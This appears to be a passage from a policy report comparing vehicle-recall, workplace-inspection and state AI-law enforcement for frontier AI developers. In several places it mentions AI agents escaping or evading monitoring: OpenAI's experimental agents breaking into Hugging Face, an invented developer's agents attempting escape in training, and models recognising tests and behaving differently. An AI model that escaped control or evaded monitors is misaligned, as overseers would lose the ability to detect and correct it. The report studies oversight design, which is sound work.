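Some of Waymo's driverless taxis drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing to let children on or off. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025, but it had already finished updating every affected car on 17 November. It could update them quickly because it runs the fleet itself.

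On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo's update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to CBT News' *nhtsa closes probe into tesla actually smart summon*. NHTSA has not yet established whether Waymo misunderstood the cause or its update worked in some traffic situations but not others.

### How long NHTSA takes

NHTSA aims to finish preliminary evaluations and recall queries within 120 days and engineering analyses within 365 days. The Inspector General checked 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and found that 26 had missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days and engineering analyses for 1,001 days. In a sample of eight investigations from 2021, seven were late, although preliminary evaluations averaged only 296 days. Half of the 2021 sample was still open when the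 auditors checked, so the improvement may be smaller than it appears.

The staff blamed delays on heavy correspondence, slow replies from manufacturers and, for rejected petitions, the time needed to word a refusal tactfully. The office grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021 but opened about as many cases a year as before. Files were also incomplete in 22 of 24 investigations subject to the documentation rules.

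Delayed recalls can be deadly. *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) recounts that NHTSA had information by 2007 that a faulty ignition switch had contributed to fatal crashes in General Motors cars, but the recall came only in 2014.

Several recent cases suggest that the targets still mean little. They are not a random sample.

| NHTSA inquiry | Opened | Closed | Time open |
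|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected braking in Teslas, preliminary evaluation | February 2022 | July 2026 | over 4 years |
| Sudden acceleration in Teslas, public petition | June 2023 | December 2026 | about 3½ years |
| Loss of power brakes or steering after a recall | February 2024 | May 2026 | 804 days |
| Engine fires from fuel leaks, recall query | April 2024 | October 2025 | 567 days |
| Failures after a 2019 recall | June 2025 | December 2025 | 165 days |
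| Autopilot remedy | April 2024 | still open | over 950 days |

All of these had a 120-day target, which for the petition was a legal deadline. NHTSA eventually rejected the petition because it thought driver error was the likely cause of the reported sudden acceleration (Faisal, 2026, *US Rejects Petition to Recall 2.2 Million Teslas Over Sudden-Acceleration Claims*). The agency closed the oldest case because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

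An investigation's closing date can exaggerate how long drivers wait for a repair. NHTSA investigated power steering failures in Teslas from July 2023 to June 2026, but Quartz (2026) reports that Tesla issued a software recall in early 2025, still about a year and a half after the investigation began.

### Citing an AI developer

A general duty clause for AI would let an agency act on a hazard before anyone has written a standard for it. The earlier example, in which Example AI left its agents unmonitored in 14 of 20 training runs, shows how the four elements might apply. Example AI's risk assessment named monitoring as its main safeguard, so it could hardly deny that it recognised the hazard. It had monitored the other six runs, so monitoring was evidently feasible.

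The other elements would be harder to establish. The law would have to protect the public and not just the developer's staff. The agency would have to prove that unmonitored agents were likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that monitoring was useful. The company could dispute the usefulness of monitoring by calling experts who think capable agents can usually evade it.

A developer that contested the citation could continue the cited practice for the two years or more that a commission judge now takes to decide. By then it would probably have replaced the model. OSHA's procedure therefore suits penalties for past conduct, or disputes over what the law requires, much better than urgent corrections. A legislature could keep the independent review but let the agency ask the judge for a temporary order at the start.

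The six-month limit would also be risky, because a developer could use up much of it by answering the agency's questions slowly. The six months should start when the agency learns of the violation.

### Recalling a model

NHTSA's powers better fit a model that people already use. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, without dealer visits, as Waymo did with its cars' software. The Autopilot case is also a useful precedent on misuse. If an agency can treat a driver-assistance system as defective because it does too little to prevent foreseeable inattention, it could treat a chatbot as defective because its safeguards do too little to block foreseeable requests for help with a weapon.

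Developers already change their models often without a regulator asking them to. A recall would also require them to describe the defect publicly, tell users and report on progress. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes a case that ended without a recall, after about 100 minor crashes and no injuries. With Autopilot, NHTSA is asking why Tesla left some later updates out of its recall when they seemed to address the same danger. An AI agency would constantly have to decide whether an update counts as a recall, and would need a rule for doing so.

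The agency would also need to test the corrected model itself. A developer might train its model to refuse the exact request that caused an incident, but a reworded request might still succeed. The agency could check for this by trying many variations of the request before and after the update, but it would need incident reports to know what to test. SB 53's reporting threshold was too high to cover the attack on Hugging Face, whereas NHTSA learns about many crashes in which nobody was hurt.

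Recall works badly for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make people delete the old one, and a user who wants the dangerous ability has good reason to keep the old version.

Neither agency's law would cover a dangerous training run before release. NHTSA's recall power applies to vehicles that a company has put on the market or on the road, and an unreleased model has no users to notify. OSHA could act if a run endangered the developer's own employees, but those employees were in no physical danger when OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face. To cover such an attack, a legislature would have to apply the duty from the start of training, extend it to outsiders' computer systems, and give the agency a way to stop a run within hours.

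## Measured effects of inspections and lawsuits

Researchers have measured the effect of workplace inspections on injuries many times, but the effect of government lawsuits on safety much less often. Both effects are hard to measure. Inspectors choose dangerous workplaces, so the workplaces they visit have more injuries than those they skip. Comparing a workplace before and after a visit doesn't solve this problem, because injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes.

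### Random inspections in California

California's workplace inspectorate picked some companies in high-injury industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, used records from 1996 to 2006 to compare 409 of these companies with 409 similar ones that the inspectorate had not chosen. After a random inspection, injuries recorded in workers' compensation claims fell by 9.5% relative to the comparison group, and their cost fell by 26%. The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales, and the inspected companies were no more likely to close.

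The Labor Department's research clearinghouse, CLEAR, rates this evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which the inspectorate drew its random sample, so they built a comparison group by matching companies on industry, region and other features. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip selected companies. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely but does not rule it out.

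### A cutoff in OSHA's inspection list

Starting in 1999, OSHA used injury records to decide which workplaces to inspect. It counted cases that led to days off work, restricted duties or a job transfer, and put workplaces above a cutoff on its primary list. In one year the cutoff was 15 cases per 100 full-time workers.

Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below. The two groups should be almost alike, except that OSHA inspected more of the first. Li and Singleton's 2017 manuscript, which covers 61,702 workplaces, puts the difference in inspection rates at 22.7 percentage points. The effect of one inspection is the difference in later injury rates divided by the difference in inspection rates. Their estimate of 1.6 fewer serious cases per 100 workers therefore implies a gap at the cutoff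 of roughly

1.6 × 0.227 = 0.36

The rate near the cutoff was about eight by then, so 1.6 fewer cases is a fall of about 20%. This fall appeared in the first calendar year after the inspection round. Li and Singleton found no significant effect in later years or on total injuries. A lower cutoff, which put workplaces on a secondary list, raised the inspection rate by only about four percentage points and made no measurable difference to safety.

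Their data also show why simple before-and-after comparisons mislead. Among workplaces above the main cutoff, serious cases fell by half in four years, from 19.1 to 9.5 per 100 workers, although fewer than a third of those workplaces had received one of these inspections.

The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) studied the same programme using a randomised trial and a comparison at the cutoff, and found no statistically significant effect with either method. Every estimate for workplaces on the primary list suggested fewer injuries after inspection, but all of them could be due to chance. The evaluators warned that this did not prove inspections were useless. When Li and Singleton limited their sample to the year of data used in the official cutoff comparison, they also found a small and statistically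 insignificant effect.

### Reconciling the results

Limited precision explains much of the disagreement. If inspections cut serious cases by 9.5%, as in California, the rate near OSHA's cutoff would fall by only about 0.8 per 100 workers, half of Li and Singleton's estimate. Their method could easily miss an effect that small. The studies also cover different workplaces. California drew workplaces from high-injury industries generally, while the cutoff comparison applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, among those with about the worst 15% of injury rates in the survey.

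A later study by the same three researchers used a much larger sample than the California study. It followed 13,251 workplaces on a list from which OSHA had chosen by lottery which to inspect. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supported the work, reports that being selected reduced injuries involving days off work by 3% over four years. For workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the fall was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections did nothing, a difference this large would still turn up by chance about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

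The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a 9% drop. Part of the difference probably comes from adjusting for inspections in the comparison group, since within three years OSHA had inspected 24% of the workplaces that lost the lottery. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or about $1,400 per injury prevented on the higher estimate and $4,250 on the lower one. Neither figure includes what employers spent on repairs. The paper also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

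Based on these studies, inspections likely prevent some injuries, probably fewer than one in ten at a typical high-risk workplace. It is unclear how long the benefit lasts, because the effect Li and Singleton found disappears after a year, while the lottery study found a reduction over five years.

### Whether penalties matter

Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement*, selected 43 studies from almost 12,000 references. They found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties do not, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*.

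Inspectors impose penalties where they find serious breaches, so fined companies have more to fix, and many of the others may have had little wrong with them. A company may also cooperate without being fined because it knows the inspector could fine it. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that inspectors should fine every company. To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the breach, researchers would need inspectors to randomly choose which of several similar offenders to fine.

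A Cochrane review of 23 studies, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013), is more sceptical. The reviewers concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, roughly the reverse of Li and Singleton's later finding. They called the effect of fines uncertain and rated the evidence as low or very low in quality. They found no usable studies of prosecutions, warnings or closures. The review therefore offers no measure of whether HSE's prohibition notice, the strongest argument for an inspectorate on grounds of speed, improves safety.

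*Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compares plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that it did not fine. After fines below $100 per worker, employment was about 5% higher and closures were rarer than at the unfined plants. After larger fines, employment was about 1% lower and the probability of closure was 70% higher. Watson suggests that managers had overlooked some cheap repairs that pay for themselves, while large fines tend to accompany expensive repairs.

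### Publicity

OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces in a year, so enforcement has to influence companies that no inspector visits. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It did not announce these cutoffs. Matthew Johnson, one of the researchers on the California study, compared the effects of cases just above and just below them.

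Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Violations fell by 73% at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the publicised one. The figure of 210 depends heavily on the method, since Johnson's 2017 manuscript gave a conservative estimate of at least 40. The manuscript also reports fewer serious accidents at the neighbouring workplaces, so the improvement went beyond paperwork.

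Bad publicity led to safer workplaces only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The most likely explanation is that workers used the publicity to demand safer conditions, and employers improved safety to avoid such demands.

Attorneys general can also create publicity, usually more than OSHA does, but other companies may learn less from it. An OSHA press release lists specific violations that an inspector has already found, so a neighbouring employer can check for the same ones. A lawsuit contains accusations, and a rival developer may learn little from a claim that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. AI developers also follow one another's troubles closely already, so they would learn less from an extra press release than a Georgia poultry plant did that had perhaps never thought about OSHA. The effect of worker pressure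 might apply to AI developers better than the effect of publicity. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but a researcher whom every competitor wants to hire has bargaining power without one.

### The tobacco settlement

The effects of lawsuits by attorneys general are hard to measure because attorneys general don't choose defendants at random, and a large settlement often changes a whole industry at once, leaving no unaffected companies for comparison. The most prominent attempt to measure how a government suit affected public health concerns the 1998 settlement between 46 states and the tobacco companies.

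Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, describe the tobacco settlement payments as a cigarette tax in disguise. The companies pay according to how many cigarettes they sell. In the mid-2000s they paid about 33 cents a pack, or 40 cents including four states' separate settlements. No state's case reached the end of a trial, so no court decided whether the companies owed the money.

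*The impact of the Master Settlement Agreement on cigarette consumption* (Sloan and Trogdon, 2004) used a nationwide sample from 1990 to 2002 to estimate how many people would have smoked without the settlements. It concluded that by 2002 the settlements had reduced smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and those over 65, and by 5% among people in between. Most of the effect came through higher prices, although other measures seemed to influence younger smokers.

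Other results are weaker. Cigarette prices rose by 45 cents, or 21%, in November 1998, and earlier research implied that smoking during pregnancy would fall by 7% to 21%. *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement on Prenatal Smoking*, based on 10 million births, reports a much smaller decline. The USDA Economic Research Service (2003) noted that consumption had fallen less than expected, and that a long-term decline with other causes was continuing. Any estimate of the settlement's effect therefore depends on how well researchers guess how much consumption would have fallen without it.

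The settlement probably improved health, but largely by making a dangerous product more expensive, so it is poor evidence that a lawsuit can make a company adopt better safeguards. Viscusi and Hersch point out that even a newcomer selling a completely safe cigarette would have had to pay under the settlement. A similar charge on AI models would reduce their use without giving any developer a reason to make its model safer.

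### Why the results transfer poorly to AI

The lottery study covered 13,251 workplaces, and its result still narrowly missed statistical significance. There are perhaps ten large frontier developers. If a state inspected five of them and the other five had more incidents, the difference could easily be due to chance or to one badly run company.

The harms that worry legislators most are also rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI causes a catastrophe with a probability of 2% a year, and that good enforcement would halve this. The chances of a decade without a catastrophe are

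0.98¹⁰ = 82% without enforcement and 0.99¹⁰ = 90% with it

A decade without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that enforcement works. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that enforcement worked or did nothing would end the decade 53% confident that it worked. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below 1% would take almost 300 years without a catastrophe.

Minor incidents are more frequent, but counting them can be misleading because closer monitoring detects more of them. Example AI, the invented developer from the earlier sections, monitored six of its 20 training runs. If agents try to escape in half of all runs, the company will detect about three attempts. Once an inspector makes it monitor every run, it will detect about ten. Its recorded attempts will roughly triple even though its safety has improved. Injury statistics have a milder version of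 this problem because employers report their own figures.

Even good data may not show whether enforcement works. OSHA collected injury records from at least 60,000 workplaces a year, yet the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2016) cited earlier audits in which OSHA could not show that reducing penalties encouraged employers to improve safety. A researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform also warns that low injury rates lead OSHA to overlook firms whose conditions "have not yet caused grave harm", a description that might fit every AI developer.

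Finally, AI changes faster than researchers can measure the effects of enforcement. Li and Singleton compared injury rates four years apart at workplaces where most hazards had probably stayed the same. An AI developer would replace its models several times in four years, so it would be hard to tell whether a change in incidents came from enforcement or from the new models.

### What enforcers could measure instead

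An enforcer could track whether safeguards work without waiting for a real failure. Suppose inspectors stage 50 escape attempts at Example AI and its monitoring catches 30, or 60%. After an improvement notice, they stage 50 more and the monitoring catches 45, or 90%. The margins of error are about 14 and 8 percentage points, so the improvement is too large to attribute to chance, and the inspectors would know this within weeks.

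| Measure | Where the figures would come from | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staged escapes that monitoring catches | Unannounced tests by inspectors or outside assessors | The developer may prepare for the kinds of escape that testers usually stage |
| Share of internet-connected runs under monitoring | Monitoring logs, checked against cloud providers' bills | A weak monitor can cover every run |
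| Time from an alert to stopping the agent | Drills and incident logs | Staff may react faster if they expect a drill |
| Share of repaired safeguards that fail again | Repeats of the original attack, with variations | Testers may miss a new way in |
| Time from an order to a verified repair | Notices, court orders and follow-up tests | The enforcer can improve its figures by ordering only easy repairs |

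An inspectorate could collect all of these figures routinely. An attorney general could obtain them by requiring the tests in a consent order, but would usually have no measurements from before the lawsuit to compare them with.

Inspectors could also adapt OSHA's lottery. There are too few developers to divide into groups, but each one carries out many training runs. Inspectors could choose some runs at random for close examination, then later test the safeguards on all the runs and compare those they had examined with the rest. This comparison would understate the benefit of inspections if examining one run prompted the developer to improve the others.

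All such measures are weakest in their link to actual harm. In industry, researchers can check whether workplaces with fewer violations also have fewer injuries, as Johnson did with serious accidents. Nobody can make that check for AI catastrophes, so enforcers would rely on an engineering argument that a monitor which catches staged escapes will also catch a real one. That argument would fail if a capable model recognised the test and behaved differently outside it.

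## AI laws and bills that combine agency and court

Measuring whether a developer's safeguards work requires the right to go in and test them. California, New York and Illinois, the first three states to pass comprehensive frontier AI laws, have not given their officials that right. Each divides enforcement between an office that collects reports and an attorney general who sues. Bills proposed in 2026 would add outside examiners and, in New York, let officials restrict model training.

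### New York's office and its attorney general

The final wording of the RAISE Act is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March. It creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office is now called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust.

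From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file with DIGIT if it builds, releases or runs frontier models in New York. The statement names the developer's main owners and the people who will answer DIGIT's questions, and the developer must renew it every two years. Large developers also fund DIGIT in proportional shares. They send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.

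DIGIT reviews the incident reports and must consider passing them to the attorney general. From 2028 it will also report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, with the incidents anonymised, and may recommend changes to the law.

Lawyers disagree about who enforces these requirements. A guide on Mondaq, written before the amended text appeared, states that only the attorney general can. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department has "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". The law firm Davis Polk writes that the attorney general and the department each enforce certain provisions.

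The statute supports Davis Polk. Under section 1427, the attorney general can sue a large developer over the same four kinds of failure as in California, for up to $1 million and then $3 million per violation. Under section 1428, DIGIT can impose a penalty itself, after notice and a hearing, but only on a company that operates without a current disclosure statement, files a false one, or does not pay its share of the office's costs. A missing or false statement costs $1,000 a day. A full year of defiance would therefore cost

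365 × $1,000 = $365,000

That is about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. The attorney general could probably sue over the same missing statement, since the act requires that document. But DIGIT cannot penalise a developer for ignoring its own safety promises.

Neither section mentions court orders to stop dangerous work, but the RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a judge, on five days' notice, to halt repeated or persistent illegality. Repeated breaches of the act would probably qualify.

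DIGIT's most important power may be writing rules. Section 1429 allows it to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as information about what a developer did after an incident. The act copies California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and California's emergency office said that definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. DIGIT could try to require reports of lesser incidents under section 1429. A developer would object that the legislature had already chosen the threshold. New York's courts strike down rules in which an agency makes a policy choice that belongs to legislators, as the state's highest court did with a smoking ban in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987).

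News coverage of the office up to mid-November mentions no draft rules. New York agencies must normally allow 60 days for public comment, so a rule proposed in December could not take effect by 1 January unless the office used its emergency procedure.

Hiring has also started late. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on 21 September that the office's first full-time employee would be its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit was still hiring. These appointments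 bring legal and compliance experience, but both bodies will still need people who can judge the quality of model tests.

### California's emergency office and the regulator it nearly had

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, as DIGIT will in New York. It must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 2027, and it can share reports with other agencies. Under SB 53 it writes almost no rules. It also cannot fine anyone, so the attorney general has to sue over every breach, even a minor one.

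Because of this split, the people who see the reports and the people who bring the cases can interpret the law differently. In August, an official from the emergency office testified that the Hugging Face attack was below the reporting threshold. That opinion did not bind the attorney general or any judge, but OpenAI could quote it if the state ever accused the company of failing to report.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, originally proposed an agency closer to an inspectorate. The Frontier Model Division would have received developers' annual certificates of compliance, issued guidance, charged fees and advised the attorney general on possible violations. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove the division because it preferred lawsuits after serious failures to enforcement before any harm, and they removed it in August.

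The final bill kept a Board of Frontier Models, with nine members drawn from industry, universities, open-source developers and specialists in weapons and security. The board would have approved regulations on which models the law covered and how private auditors should examine developers each year, but it could not have inspected or fined companies.

SB 1047 kept a duty of reasonable care but lost the technical staff who would have helped enforce it. New York did nearly the opposite with the RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million. The 2026 amendment created a specialist office, DIGIT, but removed that prohibition and cut the penalties, so DIGIT will start work without the kind of duty for which technical judgment matters most.

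### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

The enforcement clauses in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* resemble New York's. The state's emergency management agency registers large developers, collects fees, and, after a hearing, can impose penalties of $1,000 a day for disclosure failures. Only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties, which, as in New York, are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must send incident reports to both offices within 72 hours, so the attorney general does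 not have to wait for the agency to forward them. Developers also violate the act if they skip the audit it requires.

The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking. This arrangement sensibly addresses developers' worries about trade secrets and stolen model weights. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls.

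A developer with weak promises can still pass the audit, because the auditor does not have to decide whether the promises were good enough. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as Facebook did with PwC. The law bans financial interests between them and any payment that depends on the result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

The state sees less than the auditor does, because the developer sends both offices a redacted copy of the report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. The attorney general could try to subpoena the full version, though that would be easier if the office knew what had been redacted. Any penalties go to a fund for the attorney general's office, which may give the office some financial interest in bringing cases likely to end in penalties.

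### Proposals to give officials more power

In late October 2026, two New York legislators introduced a bill they call the RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, even if they have no product on sale. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes the bill's three kinds of enforcer. State-licensed examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. DIGIT could limit the computing power used for training and for automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York.

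Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for such laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as the companies' researchers. He noted that outsiders had limited access and little time to review the Hugging Face attack. A licence would help with access but would not increase the number of qualified people.

The computing limit comes closest to a prohibition notice. It would be the easiest part of the bill to challenge, because most large training runs take place outside New York. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped pens, wherever the farm was. New York could argue that it may likewise set conditions for models used in the state, but capping a training run in Texas would regulate how a model is made elsewhere more than how it is used in New York. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January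 2027, because New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026.

Governor Hochul has also suggested investigating a "kill switch", and Newsom has made similar proposals. Spangler reports that a bill in Congress from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. A developer is safer if it can shut down its agents quickly, but this ability is of limited use to the state unless someone outside the company has the authority to order the developer to use it.

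OpenAI itself asked California in August to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during development. That would address the failure at issue in the Hugging Face attack, which happened in testing. It might also help OpenAI commercially, because a statute would bind its competitors too, while the attorney general's suit seeks changes from OpenAI alone. But if each developer could write its own monitoring standard, the new duty would have the same weakness as the rest of SB 53.

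In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic defended the general approach but conceded that a clause overriding some state laws was "not precise enough", and promised to rewrite it.

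A requirement that a risk be "imminent" is hard to meet. Parliament removed the word from Britain's test for prohibition notices, and an AI agent that has escaped but not yet hurt anyone would be hard to classify as an imminent risk. Developers can argue that blocking a model is drastic enough to require strong proof. A law could address both concerns by letting an official order a pause of a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer.

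In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor can. But it is weaker against rules that apply only to companies spending billions, and the evaluators would have access to Anthropic's failures as well as its rivals'.

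### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal alternative introduced in July, would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department, appointed by the commerce secretary. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks and license private "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill's backers include Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan.

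A verifier would have a broader job than an Illinois auditor, because it would judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives it a reason not to be lenient. The bill also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is killed or injured, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports.

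The bill's standard of adequacy is surprisingly loose. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, in an invented case, that a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and its expected catastrophic losses are $12 billion. A further safeguard would cost $1 billion and cut those losses to $6 billion. Without the safeguard, the balance is already positive:

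20 − 12 = 8

The developer could therefore leave the safeguard out and still meet the definition. Under the British test, it would have to compare the safeguard's $1 billion cost with the $6 billion of losses it would prevent, and then install it. A verifier could also recommend installing it, but would find little support in the definition if the developer refused.

### One failure under each design

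Example AI, the invented developer described earlier, promised to monitor its agents but left them unmonitored in 14 of 20 training runs. Nobody was hurt, so in California and New York the company would have no critical safety incident to report. Neither state's attorney general would have a reason to investigate unless an employee spoke up or a risk summary revealed the gap. In Illinois, from 2028, a competent auditor should find the gap by comparing the company's framework with its logs, though perhaps not until months after the runs ended.

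Under the RAISE Act 2.0, an examiner could also ask whether the promised monitoring was adequate, and DIGIT might limit Example AI's computing power until the company fixed the monitoring. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would struggle to show that 14 finished runs posed an imminent catastrophe. An inspector with HSE's powers and a suitable statute could serve an improvement notice within days.

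| Design | Who inspects | Who judges | Who can stop work | Who reviews | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, for comparison | Its inspectors | The inspector | The inspector | A tribunal, then courts | Same day |
| California, SB 53 | Nobody routinely | A trial judge | A judge, under other laws | Appeals courts | Incident reports in 15 days; 118 days to sue OpenAI, under other laws |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody routinely | A trial judge; DIGIT on registration | A judge, under other laws | Appeals courts; trial courts for DIGIT's penalties | Incident reports in 72 hours; five days' notice to seek an order |
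| Illinois | Private auditors, from 2028 | A trial judge; the agency on registration | A judge, under other laws | Appeals courts; trial courts for the agency's penalties | Incident reports in 72 hours; audits once a year |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Private auditors | A trial judge | A judge | Appeals courts | Incident reports in 72 hours; no fixed time for an order |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed) | Licensed examiners | Examiners, DIGIT and judges | DIGIT, by limiting computing power, or a judge | State courts | Could be days if DIGIT need not hold a hearing first |
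| Anthropic's draft | Unlicensed evaluators | A federal judge | A federal judge | Appeals courts | A few days at best, with an emergency order |

The court's role also differs. When the attorney general sues, the judge hears the evidence and the state must prove its case. When DIGIT imposes a penalty after a hearing, a New York court generally asks only whether substantial evidence supports the decision. That deference matters little for a fine of $1,000 a day, but it would matter much more if DIGIT could cut off a developer's computing power. A company facing such an order would have a strong argument for a full and rapid hearing.

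### Federal preemption and the FTC

Congress could override much of this through preemption, the rule that a valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, but it has not done so. A presidential order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, but Trump's December 2025 order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. The White House told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation.

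Political pressure can stop a state AI bill without a lawsuit. A frontier AI bill in Utah, sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated an incumbent to win a seat in that senate.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act followed in July and was intended to avoid a patchwork by setting uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September,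 House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The strongest argument for a national rule is that it would reduce duplicate paperwork. Three states will soon require similar frameworks and reports on slightly different schedules, and New York and Illinois will also require large developers to register. To limit this duplication, New York's office can accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, and Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules more broadly if those rules also require audits. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a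 platform that financial regulators already use, which would reduce duplication without taking away any state's power to sue. Preempting the state laws before a federal enforcer existed would remove the only authorities that can currently penalise a developer for the breach itself when it breaks its published framework.

The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry does not depend on new legislation. In October, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents. As far as news reports show, it had not filed a public complaint against either company by early December. If the agency brings a case, it can use its own procedure or go to court. In its own procedure, an administrative judge hears the evidence, the commissioners make the final decision, and the company can appeal to a federal appeals court. For urgent conduct, the agency can ask a federal judge for a preliminary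 injunction. Its staff could use either route to challenge a misleading safety claim. A case against a developer that had promised little would be harder, because staff would have to prove that its testing was unfair to consumers, most of whom had never used the model.
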